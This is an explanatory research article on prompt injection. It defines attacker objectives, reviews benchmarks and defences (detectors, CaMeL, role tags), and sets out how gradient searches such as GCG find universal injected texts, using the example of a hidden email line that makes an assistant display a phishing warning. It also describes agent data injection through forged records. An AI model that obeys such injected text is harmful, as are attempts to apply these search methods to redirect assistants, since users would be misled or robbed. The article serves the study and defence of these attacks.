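# Prompt injection as an optimisation problem: attack objectives, universal injected texts found by gradient, and what they show about defences

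## How outside text can redirect an application built on a language model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM). These LLM-integrated applications send the model the user's instruction together with data from elsewhere, and use its reply. Email assistants, search assistants and tools that screen job applications all work this way. The attacker puts an instruction into the data, and the application then does what the attacker wants instead of what its user asked. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) note in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks common weaknesses in software, puts prompt injection first on its list for such applications.

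Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a stranger. At the bottom of the email, in white text on a white background that the user never notices, the sender has instructed the assistant to open its reply with a warning that her account will close today unless she confirms her password at a certain address. The attack succeeds if the assistant puts this warning at the top of its reply instead of returning an ordinary summary. The warning then looks like any other output of a program she trusts. The attacker can do this without access to her assistant and without any mistake on her part.

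The possible damage depends on what the application can do. If an assistant only writes summaries, a hidden line of text can make it mislead its user. If it can also search the user's mailbox and send messages, a similar line could make it forward private emails.

### One sequence for instruction and data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the model predicts a token, appends it to the sequence, and predicts again from the longer sequence, as *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes.

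An instruction can therefore affect the output only by changing token probabilities. The user's request for a summary makes the model more likely to begin a summary, while the hidden line in the email makes it more likely to begin a warning. The application joins the request and the email into one prompt, so the model processes both as a single sequence.

SQL injection is a similar flaw in older software. SQL is a language for querying databases, and if a program pastes a visitor's input straight into an SQL query, an attacker can type a command where a name should go. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the input separately so that it never executes the input. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for the same fix for prompt injection, through an interface with one slot for the instruction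 and others for the data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model has no such internal distinction and only computes the next token. David C infers that nobody may ever be able to rule out prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries rule out SQL injection. This inference is based on how the models work, and a defence that held up for years would be evidence against it.

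Modern applications wrap each stretch of text in role tags that mark it as coming from the developer, the user or an outside tool. Text with the tool label is meant to inform the reply and never command it, but the tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests how much these tags matter. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input, to recognise the tag. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model, and found that style outweighed the tags. The probe gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation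 wrapped in user tags.

This seems to matter for attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can act through tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, and some other quality of the more successful texts could explain it. Ye and colleagues also tested an intervention, though on a different attack that imitates the model's reasoning. When they reworded those texts to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On this account, the hidden line in the email is more dangerous the more it sounds like something the user would type.

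### From the first reports to the email attack

According to *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), Jon Cefalu reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and it stayed confidential until Riley Goodside made it public that September. Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and print a mocking phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, and did so again after he added a long warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day.

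Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how often such attacks succeed. Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and attacked them with short handwritten inputs. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model print a particular string; in prompt leaking, the attacker tries to read the developer's instructions. Hijacking succeeded in 58.6% of cases with a hostile string and 70% with a harmless one, while the best leaking attack succeeded in 23.6%. Perez and Ribeiro also compared five versions of GPT-3. The most capable was the easiest to hijack, at 58.6%, compared with only 13.8% for the weakest. One plausible explanation is that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following the attacker's instructions.

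In these experiments the application's own user typed the attack. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks that someone else places in text the application reads, which they called indirect prompt injection. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the visitor, could steer the Bing Chat sidebar when it processed the page. Emails, shared code and personal documents could also carry an attack. They described how an email assistant that reads and sends mail might pass an injection on to the next mailbox, as a computer worm does. They gave demonstrations and did not count successes over many trials, so their work shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

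### Three attacks that share a vocabulary

People use "prompt injection" for different things, and Willison (2024) complained that many of them actually mean jailbreaking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) separates the cases by who attacks. It classes the email attack as indirect prompt injection, because a third party carries it out and the user is often the victim. From here on, "prompt injection" alone means this indirect kind. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something that overrides the developer's instructions, perhaps to make the assistant reveal them. A jailbreak also comes from the user, who wants to get past restrictions on what the model will produce, for example to obtain dangerous advice that it would normally refuse to give.

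The sender of the email faces a different technical problem from someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, who knows the whole conversation and can try again after a refusal. The sender writes only once, and does not know whether the user will ask for a summary, a translation or a list of dates, or what other messages the application will add to the prompt. His text therefore has to work whatever the user asks and whatever else the prompt contains.

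### Four families of defence

Developers have tried to protect applications in four main ways, often in combination:

- Warnings or delimiters in the prompt: the application encloses the email in markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as material to summarise.
- Detectors and filters: a separate check blocks or rewrites suspicious emails before the model processes them. A perplexity filter, for instance, rejects text that a language model finds very improbable.
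- Fine-tuning of the model: the developer trains it further on examples in which the correct reply ignores instructions inside the data.
- Limits on what the application may do: ordinary program code prevents the assistant from sending mail while it handles a stranger's message, whatever the model outputs.

David C's post compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on his behalf. It mainly argues that designers should limit what a confused model can do, because attackers will still be able to confuse it. Such limits work well against an attack that makes the assistant forward the user's correspondence, but they do little against one that puts a false warning at the top of her summary, because the assistant must be free to write summaries.

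### An attack as a search

An attacker can try wordings by hand or have a computer search for them. The search needs a number, called the loss, that falls as the attack gets closer to working. To define the loss, the attacker first chooses a target sentence, which is the exact opening of the desired reply, such as the first words of the false warning. The model gives this sentence a probability based on the user's request, the email and the injected text (the text the attacker has added). That probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this product.

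Suppose the target sentence has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the loss (its negative natural logarithm) is about 4.6. A different injected text raises all three probabilities to 0.9. The product is then about 0.73 and the loss about 0.3, so the second text is much better for the attacker. A low loss means that the model will probably begin its reply as the attacker wishes, but it doesn't show whether the user will then give away her password.

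The gradient helps the attacker find better injected text. It is a list of numbers, computed from the model's internals, that estimates how the loss would respond to small changes at each position in the text. The estimate is rough because tokens can only be replaced whole. A search can still use it to shortlist replacements and then run the model on them to check which one lowers the loss, as the algorithm Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) does.

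All this requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. With query-only access, he can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST notes that some services also return token probabilities, while others return only text. The sender of the email cannot query the user's assistant at all. He could open his own account with the same service, or optimise his text on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the model behind the assistant.

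### What a success rate measures

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack meets a stated criterion for success. If they plant the hidden line in 200 emails and 30 of the summaries open with the warning, the ASR is 15%. The criterion needs care, because searching for the attacker's web address anywhere in the reply would also count a summary that quotes the hidden line to alert the user to it.

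The choice of attacks matters at least as much. A developer might build a filter that blocks every email containing one well-known phrase for overriding instructions, and find that it stops 95 of 100 attacks in a fixed attack set, a list written before the filter existed. An attacker who knows about the filter can then give the same order in other words, and David C observes that the possible rewordings are endless. This is an adaptive attack, one that somebody designs or optimises with knowledge of the defence. If it gets through 60 times in 100, the first test overestimated the filter's robustness, because the relevant attacker would find more successful attacks than the test did. NIST similarly cautions that tests of direct attacks may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

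A test can also underestimate robustness by reporting a higher number of successful attacks than the relevant attacker would achieve. This happens, for example, when researchers use gradients that no outsider could obtain, or when they count harmless replies as successes. The same white-box result can therefore be a fair warning about an open model but overstate the risk to a closed one.

### Two obstacles in 2024

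Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, tried to remove two obstacles to measuring the threat. The first was that researchers had given the attacker different goals and scored each one differently. Perez and Ribeiro checked whether the model printed a string or revealed its instructions. Liu, Jia and colleagues checked whether the application carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's, such as answering "yes" to a question about a job applicant's experience. Greshake and colleagues considered attacks that persuade the user to hand over information. A score of 58.6% on the first kind of test therefore can't be compared with a score on the last. Liu, Yu and colleagues propose three objectives to cover all these goals: the same reply every time, fixed content followed by a relevant answer, and a relevant answer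 with the attacker's content worked into it.

The other obstacle was that people wrote nearly all the attacks by hand. In their benchmark, Liu, Jia and colleagues tested ten defences with five attacks, each a simple recipe, such as a special character, a phrase that announces a change of task, or a fake answer that makes the user's request look finished. They called this a minimal baseline for later defences. Liu, Yu and colleagues objected that handwritten attacks are hard to produce at scale and succeed much less often when the user's instruction or the data changes. Handwritten attacks are also hard to adapt to a new defence, so a defence may look strong only because nobody has rewritten the attacks to suit it. With a gradient search, the attacker can include the defence when computing the loss and run the search again.

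## Formal definitions: what the attacker is trying to achieve

Anyone who wants to count successful attacks, or have a computer search for better ones, must first define success. Researchers have defined it in several ways since 2022, and the same reply from the email assistant can count as a success under one definition but not another.

### From printed strings to injected tasks

Perez and Ribeiro's two goals, goal hijacking and prompt leaking, are the oldest and the easiest to check. In goal hijacking, the attacker wants the assistant to print a chosen string, here the false warning about the account, and a scorer only has to compare the output with that string. Prompt leaking fits the email case poorly because the assistant would reveal its instructions to its own user. The sender never sees the reply, so he gains only if the assistant can also send messages out.

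Liu, Jia and colleagues replaced the string with a task, meaning an instruction plus the data it applies to. The user's target task has an instruction s ("summarise this") and data x (the email). Normally the application returns f(s ⊕ x), where f is the model and ⊕ joins two texts. The attacker has an injected task, for example the instruction "print" with the text of the warning as its data. He inserts this task into the email, and the application sends the model s together with the compromised email. The attack succeeds if the application completes the injected task instead of the target task.

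Printing a string is then one injected task among many. The injected task can also be of the same kind as the user's. For example, someone who posts spam may want the filter to answer "non-spam", which is a normal answer but the wrong one. Because the definition says "instead", on a strict reading the attack fails if the assistant prints the warning and then summarises the email correctly, although a user may well be more inclined to trust a warning that comes with a good summary.

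### Three objectives and their target sentences

Liu, Yu and colleagues define the attack by the reply alone. Let I be the user's instruction, D the outside data and S the injected text. Without an attack, LM(I ⊕ D) = R^B, the ordinary reply. The attacker looks for an S such that LM(I ⊕ D ⊕ S) = R^T, a target response that differs from R^B. Since he knows neither I nor what else the prompt will contain, one S has to work for many combinations. To find it, Liu, Yu and colleagues take N training instructions and M pieces of training data, and minimise the sum of

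−log P(R^T_nm | I_n, D_m, S)

over all pairs of n and m. Each term is the loss from the previous section for one instruction and one piece of data. The subscripts on R^T mean that the target can change from pair to pair.

What R^T should be depends on which of three objectives the attacker has. With a static objective he wants the same response every time, regardless of instruction and data. With a semi-dynamic objective he wants fixed content first and then content relevant to the user's input. With a dynamic objective he wants a response that is relevant to the user's instruction throughout but has his own information worked into it. Each objective gets its own form of target sentence:

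| Objective | What the sender of the email wants | General form of the target sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The warning and nothing else | Fixed text, then the token that ends a reply |
| Semi-dynamic | The warning, then a summary | Fixed text, a line break, then words that announce the response to "[user's instruction]" |
| Dynamic | A claim that the summary must wait until she confirms her password | A false statement about "[user's instruction]", then a phrase that begins to give a reason |

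The end token in the first row stops the model from continuing with the summary after it prints the warning. The other two sentences are deliberately unfinished. Once the model has written that it cannot summarise the email, "and that is because", it will probably invent a reason. Researchers had already used this method for jailbreaks, with a target sentence in which the model agrees to answer a harmful question.

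Two of the target sentences contain the user's own instruction, which the sender does not know. He can still write the targets because he runs the search beforehand, on training instructions that he has chosen himself. Each target quotes its training instruction, such as a request for a summary or a translation. A single S can achieve a low loss on all of them only if it makes the model copy whatever instruction it finds in the prompt. During the real attack, the model therefore copies the user's instruction into its reply. If the sender left the instruction out, the target would be identical for every request, and nothing in the loss would tie the reply to what the user asked.

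Liu, Yu and colleagues treat prompt leaking as a variant of the semi-dynamic objective because its target sentence has the same format, with a few fixed words that announce the previous instruction followed by the instruction itself. It fits the definition of that objective less well, since a reply that repeats the user's instruction hardly answers it.

A static attack succeeds only if the whole reply exactly matches the chosen phrase. For the other two objectives, the reply must contain a keyword, such as the attacker's web address, and a second language model must also classify the reply as containing information relevant to the user's instruction. So the warning followed by a good summary, which was a doubtful case for Liu, Jia and colleagues, fails the static test but passes the semi-dynamic one.

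Liu, Yu and colleagues say that the three objectives cover earlier research. Goal hijacking falls under the static objective, as does an injected task whose answer the attacker knows in advance, such as the "yes" that gets a job applicant through automated screening. Persuading a user to give away information falls under the dynamic objective. This seems about right for the work they considered, but other researchers have defined the attacker's aim in ways that fit the three objectives less well.

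### Attacks without a written target

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, split the injected text into two parts. The payload is the order itself, say to warn the user about her account. The execution trigger is the text around it, which gets the model to treat the payload as an instruction and not as part of an email. Write α for the payload, Υ for the trigger, Σ for the application's prompt and G for the model's reply. An ideal trigger satisfies

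G(Σ(Υ(α))) ≡ G(α)

for every payload and every prompt. In words, the reply to the whole prompt should be equivalent to the reply that the model would give if somebody typed the payload alone. Equivalent replies can differ in wording as long as they serve the attacker equally well.

A gradient search can't optimise equivalence directly. Pasquini and colleagues therefore run the model on the payload alone and search for a trigger that makes the resulting answer more likely, with the most weight on its first tokens. The attacker never has to write a target sentence. He can also compute one trigger and change the payload later, whereas the S of Liu, Yu and colleagues is specific to the warning he optimised it for. These triggers did much better than handwritten ones on open models.

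Under this definition, if the model would refuse the payload when a user typed it, a perfect trigger produces the same refusal. G(α) is the response to the payload without the email, so a reply that also summarises the email cannot be equivalent to it. The definition therefore excludes the semi-dynamic and dynamic objectives. Pasquini and colleagues intend this exclusion because they want the trigger to override the original task.

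Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models*, add text to a question so that the model answers incorrectly, without choosing a target response. They aim to maximise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's distributions over replies y to the clean text x and the altered text x′, KL(p(y|x), p(y|x′)). To compute it, one takes the natural logarithm of each reply's probability before the change divided by its probability after, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the probabilities from before. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. If the added text makes both answers equally likely, the divergence is about 0.37. If it reverses the two percentages, the divergence is about 1.76.

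To turn this into a method, Zhang and colleagues represent texts as vectors and assume that replies follow a Gaussian distribution around the question. If the distribution has the same covariance for both texts, maximising the divergence means maximising the Mahalanobis distance between x and x′ (the distance scaled by that covariance). This is a strong assumption about how language models answer questions, and the next steps are even less rigorous. The method keeps the distance below a bound, although the objective was to make it as large as possible. And because the attacker doesn't know the covariance, the researchers settle for a sentence whose vector has a chosen cosine similarity to that of the original. Another language model writes the sentence from the question's subject, synonyms for its verb and object, and a random number. This needs no access to the model under attack, not even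 queries. If such sentences often succeed, that shows they distract models, but it doesn't show that they come close to the largest possible divergence.

This attack succeeds on the email whenever the summary is wrong enough. That would suit a saboteur, but it wouldn't get the sender the password he wants. In the notation of Liu, Yu and colleagues, the attack rules out R^B without specifying any R^T, so none of the three objectives applies.

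### A reply and its consequences

Even an attacker who has a specific reply in mind usually wants something else, such as the password, and neither the loss nor the success test measures whether the attacker gets it. Two versions of the warning could be equally likely to appear and do equally well on the success test, even if one fools half of all users and the other almost nobody.

An agent's reply can cause harm more directly, because software may act on it. One of the semi-dynamic examples from Liu, Yu and colleagues begins with a destructive system command, marked as an action, and follows it with an ordinary summary. Whether the command does any damage depends on how the application handles it.

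More recent work on agents defines the attacker's objective as an action by the agent. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker maximises the probability that the agent executes a chosen action at any step of its run. In *AgentVisor* (2026), the attacker wants the agent to make an unauthorised tool call, meaning one that departs from both the developer's instructions and the user's intent.

A tool call is also a string of tokens, so an attacker could in principle use one as his target sentence. However, an agent that reads the stranger's email may look up a contact or open another message before it forwards the mailbox, so the search would have to raise the probability of the call given a history that does not exist yet. The condition in *AgentVisor* also depends on what the user wanted, which no string can capture, since forwarding a message to an outside address can be theft in one session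 and legitimate in another.

### Replies that are almost right

Suppose the stranger's email belongs to a thread in which a colleague has set a meeting for ten o'clock. The stranger adds a line asking that any summary give the time as eleven. The user gets a good summary with the wrong meeting time. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, call this near-target prompt injection. They suspect that the usual tests miss it because those tests mostly use orders that plainly depart from the user's task.

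They define near targets as the incorrect or harmful outcomes within some distance ε of a legitimate reference reply. An attack succeeds if the model follows the injected instruction and commits the specified violation, even if the rest of the reply differs from the target. In practice, they choose targets without measuring ε. They prompt a language model to propose replies that keep most of the reference, each with an instruction to produce it, and then filter the proposals with automatic checks and human validation.

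The resulting benchmark, NTBench, has one track for incorrect targets and one for harmful targets, such as a correct announcement that also discloses a private phone number. Gong and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of language tasks. For each task, they made three near-target attempts per track and, for comparison, three attempts with existing injections that don't depend on the task, such as telling the user to log in at some website. They fixed all the attacks in advance, used the same ones on every model, and did not count a violation if it also occurred without the injection. The table gives ASR@3, the percentage of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

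| Model | Existing injections | Incorrect targets | Harmful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |

The first row is perhaps the most informative, since Meta trained that model specifically to resist prompt injection. In simulated agent tasks from two benchmarks, incorrect targets succeeded in 7.5% to 43.4% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, while existing injections succeeded in at most 6.3%. The agent comparison is less even than the other one because a near-target attack counts as successful once the agent issues the specified tool call with the right key arguments, whereas an existing injection must change the simulated environment.

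These figures overstate what the sender of the email could do, because the model that wrote the attacks was given the user's request and a correct answer. The violations also vary a lot in importance, and one only moves a recurring payment from 1 April to 2 April. But when three experts checked samples of the language targets, they confirmed an error in 91.3% of those meant to be incorrect and harm in 86.7% of those meant to be harmful.

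This resembles the dynamic objective, and the summary with the wrong time meets its definition because it is relevant to the user's instruction and includes the attacker's information. In the examples that Liu, Yu and colleagues give, however, the assistant makes an excuse and never does the task. Their form of target sentence does not work here, because the altered summary may begin with exactly the same words as the correct one and differ only forty tokens later. A high probability for the opening therefore does not show whether the attack will succeed. The attacker would have to write out the altered passage for each piece of data separately, and could then hardly expect one universal injected text to produce all of them. The three objectives describe near-target injection but do not provide a usable loss for it.

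### False facts in place of orders

An instruction to report the wrong time is still an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe attacks that can do without one. They divide an agent's data into a trusted part D_T, which the agent or its tools generate, and an untrusted part D_U, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address belongs to D_T and the body to D_U. The attacker plants his text D_A in the body either way, and the difference lies in what the model takes it for (‖ means that one text contains the other):

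- Instruction injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U)). The model responds almost as if the attacker's text were part of the instruction.
- Agent data injection: LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U)). The model responds almost as if the attacker's text were trusted data.

For the second kind, the stranger could format part of his email to look like a separate email from the user's bank. The assistant then reports that her bank is about to close her account. It has done what she asked, and its summary would be correct if the bank had really written. A scorer that sees only the reply could not tell that anything had gone wrong.

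The forged data may still include an action for the agent to carry out. In one demonstration, a user asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. An outsider has posted a comment that imitates one by the maintainer and suggests a command, which the agent then proposes to run. The user has to approve the command, but the agent presents it as the maintainer's advice. The comment does not contain an instruction to depart from the user's task.

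Such forgeries are an old problem in software, where an attacker must reproduce the separators between records exactly. With language models, an approximate imitation can be enough. Choi and colleagues tried several imitation separators on GPT-5.2 in JSON, a common data format. The attack succeeded in 35.8% to 43.3% of cases, even with characters that an ordinary program would not accept as separators. Over 157 test cases and six models, it succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON and in 33.3% to 100% with simplified web pages.

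They also compared the two kinds of attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, again with GPT-5.2. Without any added defence, 0.2% of 935 existing instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. Of the defences that they then added, only one stopped every data injection, and the others let through between 22.2% and 50.0%. The results for four of them show how much they differed:

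- A detector for injected instructions flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections.
- A checker that compares the agent's actions with the user's request allowed 94 of the 108, because the actions did fit the request.
- The strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data comes from, stopped all of them, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.
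- Random codes attached to the field names, which an outsider cannot guess, reduced the success rate to 28.7% and cost only about three points of ordinary performance.

The contrast between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates how much more dangerous data injection is. AgentDojo's instruction injections have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models against similar attacks, whereas Choi and colleagues wrote the data injections for this study. Newly written instruction injections might have succeeded more often. The attacker must also know the format in which the agent receives its data, though they can often learn it by running the agent themselves.

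Data injection falls outside the definition of Liu, Jia and colleagues, who specify that an attack injects an instruction, with or without data, but "not bare data". It does satisfy the equation of Liu, Yu and colleagues, where S can be any text, but so do many changes that aren't attacks. For example, if a colleague adds a truthful postscript to an email, the summary changes and so differs from R^B, just as it would after an attack.

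### The same sentence in different contexts

Somebody has to decide which influences on the reply are illegitimate, and the injected text alone often doesn't settle it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary of the document, this is something to summarise. If she has told the agent to follow the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. They therefore classify each attack together with the user's task and the system that processes it, along nine dimensions with two categories each:

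1. whether the system's policy treats the source as trusted;
2. whether the attack comes in one piece or in several;
3. whether the user can see it;
4. whether a person could understand it directly once it was visible;
5. whether it takes effect only under a stated condition;
6. whether it aims to change what the agent stores for later tasks, such as its memory;
7. whether it concerns the topic of the user's request;
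8. whether it aims to change which actions the agent takes, or only the content of its actions and replies;
9. whether it aims to leave the user's original task intact.

The hidden warning in the email comes from an untrusted source and arrives in one piece. It is invisible but would be easy to understand if seen, has no condition, does not alter the agent's memory, is off topic and changes only content. The static version of the attack disrupts the user's task, while the semi-dynamic version preserves it. A line that makes the summary give a wrong meeting time differs mainly in being on topic. The labels describe what the attacker intends, so they stay the same if the attack fails. Agent data injection is harder to place, because Chang and colleagues classify injected instructions and a forged email record need not contain one. The forged record works by making the model misjudge its source,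 and source is the first of the nine properties.

Chang and colleagues used the scheme to examine nine benchmarks. Most of the attacks were visible, in one piece, directly understandable, unconditional and without effect on the agent's memory. Any two dimensions can combine in four ways, which makes 144 combinations over all pairs, and 19 of these appeared in none of the benchmarks. Most of the missing combinations were of rarer properties, such as being split into several pieces and altering memory.

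To test whether this matters, the researchers took 40 attacks from AgentDojo's office tasks, none of which had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, and had another model rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, on topic and aimed only at content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. The rate was 20% with the MELON defence added and 2.5% with CaMeL. The researchers had chosen GPT-5.6 Luna partly because it resisted all the original attacks, so the rate could only go up. They also changed three properties at once, so we can't tell which one made the difference.

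## Mathematical analysis: how a gradient search finds one text for many requests

Liu, Yu and colleagues search for one injected text S that works whatever the user asks, using a method that other researchers had developed for fooling text classifiers and for jailbreaks. Each step is fairly simple, and most of the difficulty arises because text consists of whole tokens.

### One loss for many requests

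For one training instruction I and one piece of data D, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target sentence, as before. If the sentence has the tokens r_1 to r_l, the loss can be written as a sum:

J(S, I, D) = −Σ_j log P(r_j | I, D, S, r_1 … r_(j−1))

A rise in the probability of any one token therefore lowers it. The universal loss adds up all the pairs of N instructions and M pieces of data:

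L(S) = Σ_n Σ_m J(S, I_n, D_m)

S is the same in every term, and the search can change nothing else.

A text with a lower total loss can succeed on fewer requests. Suppose there are five training pairs. One text gives the target sentence a probability of 0.9 on four pairs and 0.001 on the fifth, for a total loss of about 7.3. Another gives it 0.3 on all five, for a total of about 6.0. The second text has the lower loss, but if the model samples its replies from these probabilities, the second text produces the target sentence 1.5 times in five on average, and the first 3.6 times. The logarithm penalises very small probabilities so heavily that the search tends towards texts that work tolerably well on every request.

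*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) defines the same kind of objective for earlier language systems as an expected loss over all inputs from some distribution. An attacker can't compute that expectation, because he would need every request users will ever make. He uses a small sample instead, so a low L(S) is direct evidence only about the pairs in that sample.

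### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Text cannot be changed by small amounts the way an image can. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, see whether the loss falls, and continue in the same direction, but no token lies one per cent of the way from "account" to "password". Trying every possible text is also infeasible. Liu, Yu and colleagues use an S of 150 tokens, and Llama 2, the model they attack, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 10^676 possible texts. Even if the attacker changes only one token of the current text, there are 150 × 32,000 = 4.8 million candidates, and the model would have to be run on each of them once per training pair.

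Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheaper way for text classifiers. They represent each token (in their main experiments, each character) as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the place of that token and 0 everywhere else. The model's first operation multiplies this vector by a table of numbers. The multiplication works equally well on fractions, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry, even though only whole tokens make real text. Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. To a first approximation, the loss therefore changes by

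ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes the gradient, which gives these derivatives for all positions and all tokens at once. The attacker gets 4.8 million estimates with roughly the computation of a few runs of the model. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to raise a classifier's loss, so they looked for the largest positive change. In one of their examples, changing one letter in "mood" moved the classifier's label for a news item from "World" at 57% to "Science and Technology" at 95%. The sender of the email wants to lower his loss, so he looks for the most negative change.

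These estimates can be badly wrong. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but a replacement goes all the way from one token to another. The points in between are mixtures of tokens that never occur in training, and the loss may curve in any direction there. The estimates also assume that all other tokens stay the same, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each change when they make several.

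The search can instead treat tokens as continuous values and round them to real tokens afterwards. Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this, taking small steps and then jumping to the nearest token, and found that it converged more slowly than the linear estimate. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, compared their own method with two continuous ones at making Vicuna-7B, an open model, output 100 harmful strings exactly. Their method produced 88 of the strings, and the continuous methods produced none.

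### Measuring before choosing

The method that Zou and colleagues introduced is GCG. It uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and one step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each position of S.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative derivatives. (The term ∂J/∂x_a belongs to the token already there and is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking.)
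3. Draw B candidate texts at random, each of which makes one replacement from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate to measure its true loss, and continue from the candidate with the lowest.

Liu, Yu and colleagues set k to 128 and B to 256. With 150 positions, the shortlist holds 19,200 replacements, and the search measures just over 1% of them at each step.

A toy example shows what the shortlist and the measurement each contribute. Suppose the search may change only one position in S, there are two training requests, and the candidates are a, b and c. The search shortlists two of the candidates.

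| Candidate | Estimated change, request 1 | Estimated change, request 2 | Sum of estimates | Measured total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | not measured |
| b | −1.5 | −1.4 | −2.9 | −1.2 |
| c | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

If the sender cared only about request 1, he would choose a, which should make the target sentence about 20 times as probable there (e^3.0). But a should also make it about seven times less probable on request 2. Candidate b is not the best for either request, but it has the best estimated total because it should make the target sentence at least four times as probable on both. The search shortlists b and c and runs the model on them. The measured totals are −1.2 for b and −1.6 for c, so the search keeps c. Both estimates overstated the improvement, b's by more, and without the measurement the search would have kept b. Candidate a might have turned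 out better than either, but the search never measures it.

The example also shows that a shared text does less well than separate ones. By the estimates, the sender could get −3.0 and −2.5 with a separate text for each request, a total of −5.5, while the best shared choice totals −2.9. In general, the lowest possible universal loss is at least the sum of the lowest losses for the separate pairs, and it equals that sum only if a single text is best for all of them. Measurements of GCG attacks on agents are consistent with this. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), texts optimised for one task succeeded in 61.3% of cases on the open model Qwen3-4B, and universal texts in 47.5%. These figures come from 20 combinations of user task and injected task on which the optimisation had already had some success, so we can infer little from them about how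 often the search works at all.

AutoPrompt, an earlier method, combined gradient estimates with measured losses in nearly the same way as GCG, but at each step it picked one position in advance and measured replacements only there. With the same number of measurements per step, AutoPrompt produced 25% of the harmful strings on Vicuna-7B and 3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 88% and 57% for GCG. Apparently, some positions have no useful replacement at a given step, so AutoPrompt wastes the step when it picks one of them.

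When searching over many prompts, Zou and colleagues scale each prompt's gradient to the same length before adding the gradients together. If all the estimates for request 2 in the table were ten times as large, the sums would be +17.0 for a, −15.5 for b and −24.5 for c, and request 1 would hardly affect the ranking. Scaling prevents this, although the scaled sum no longer estimates the change in L(S). They also start with a single prompt and add another only when the current text succeeds on all the earlier ones, which worked better for them than optimising on every prompt from the start. The algorithm of Liu, Yu and colleagues instead sums the unscaled gradients over the whole training set at every step.

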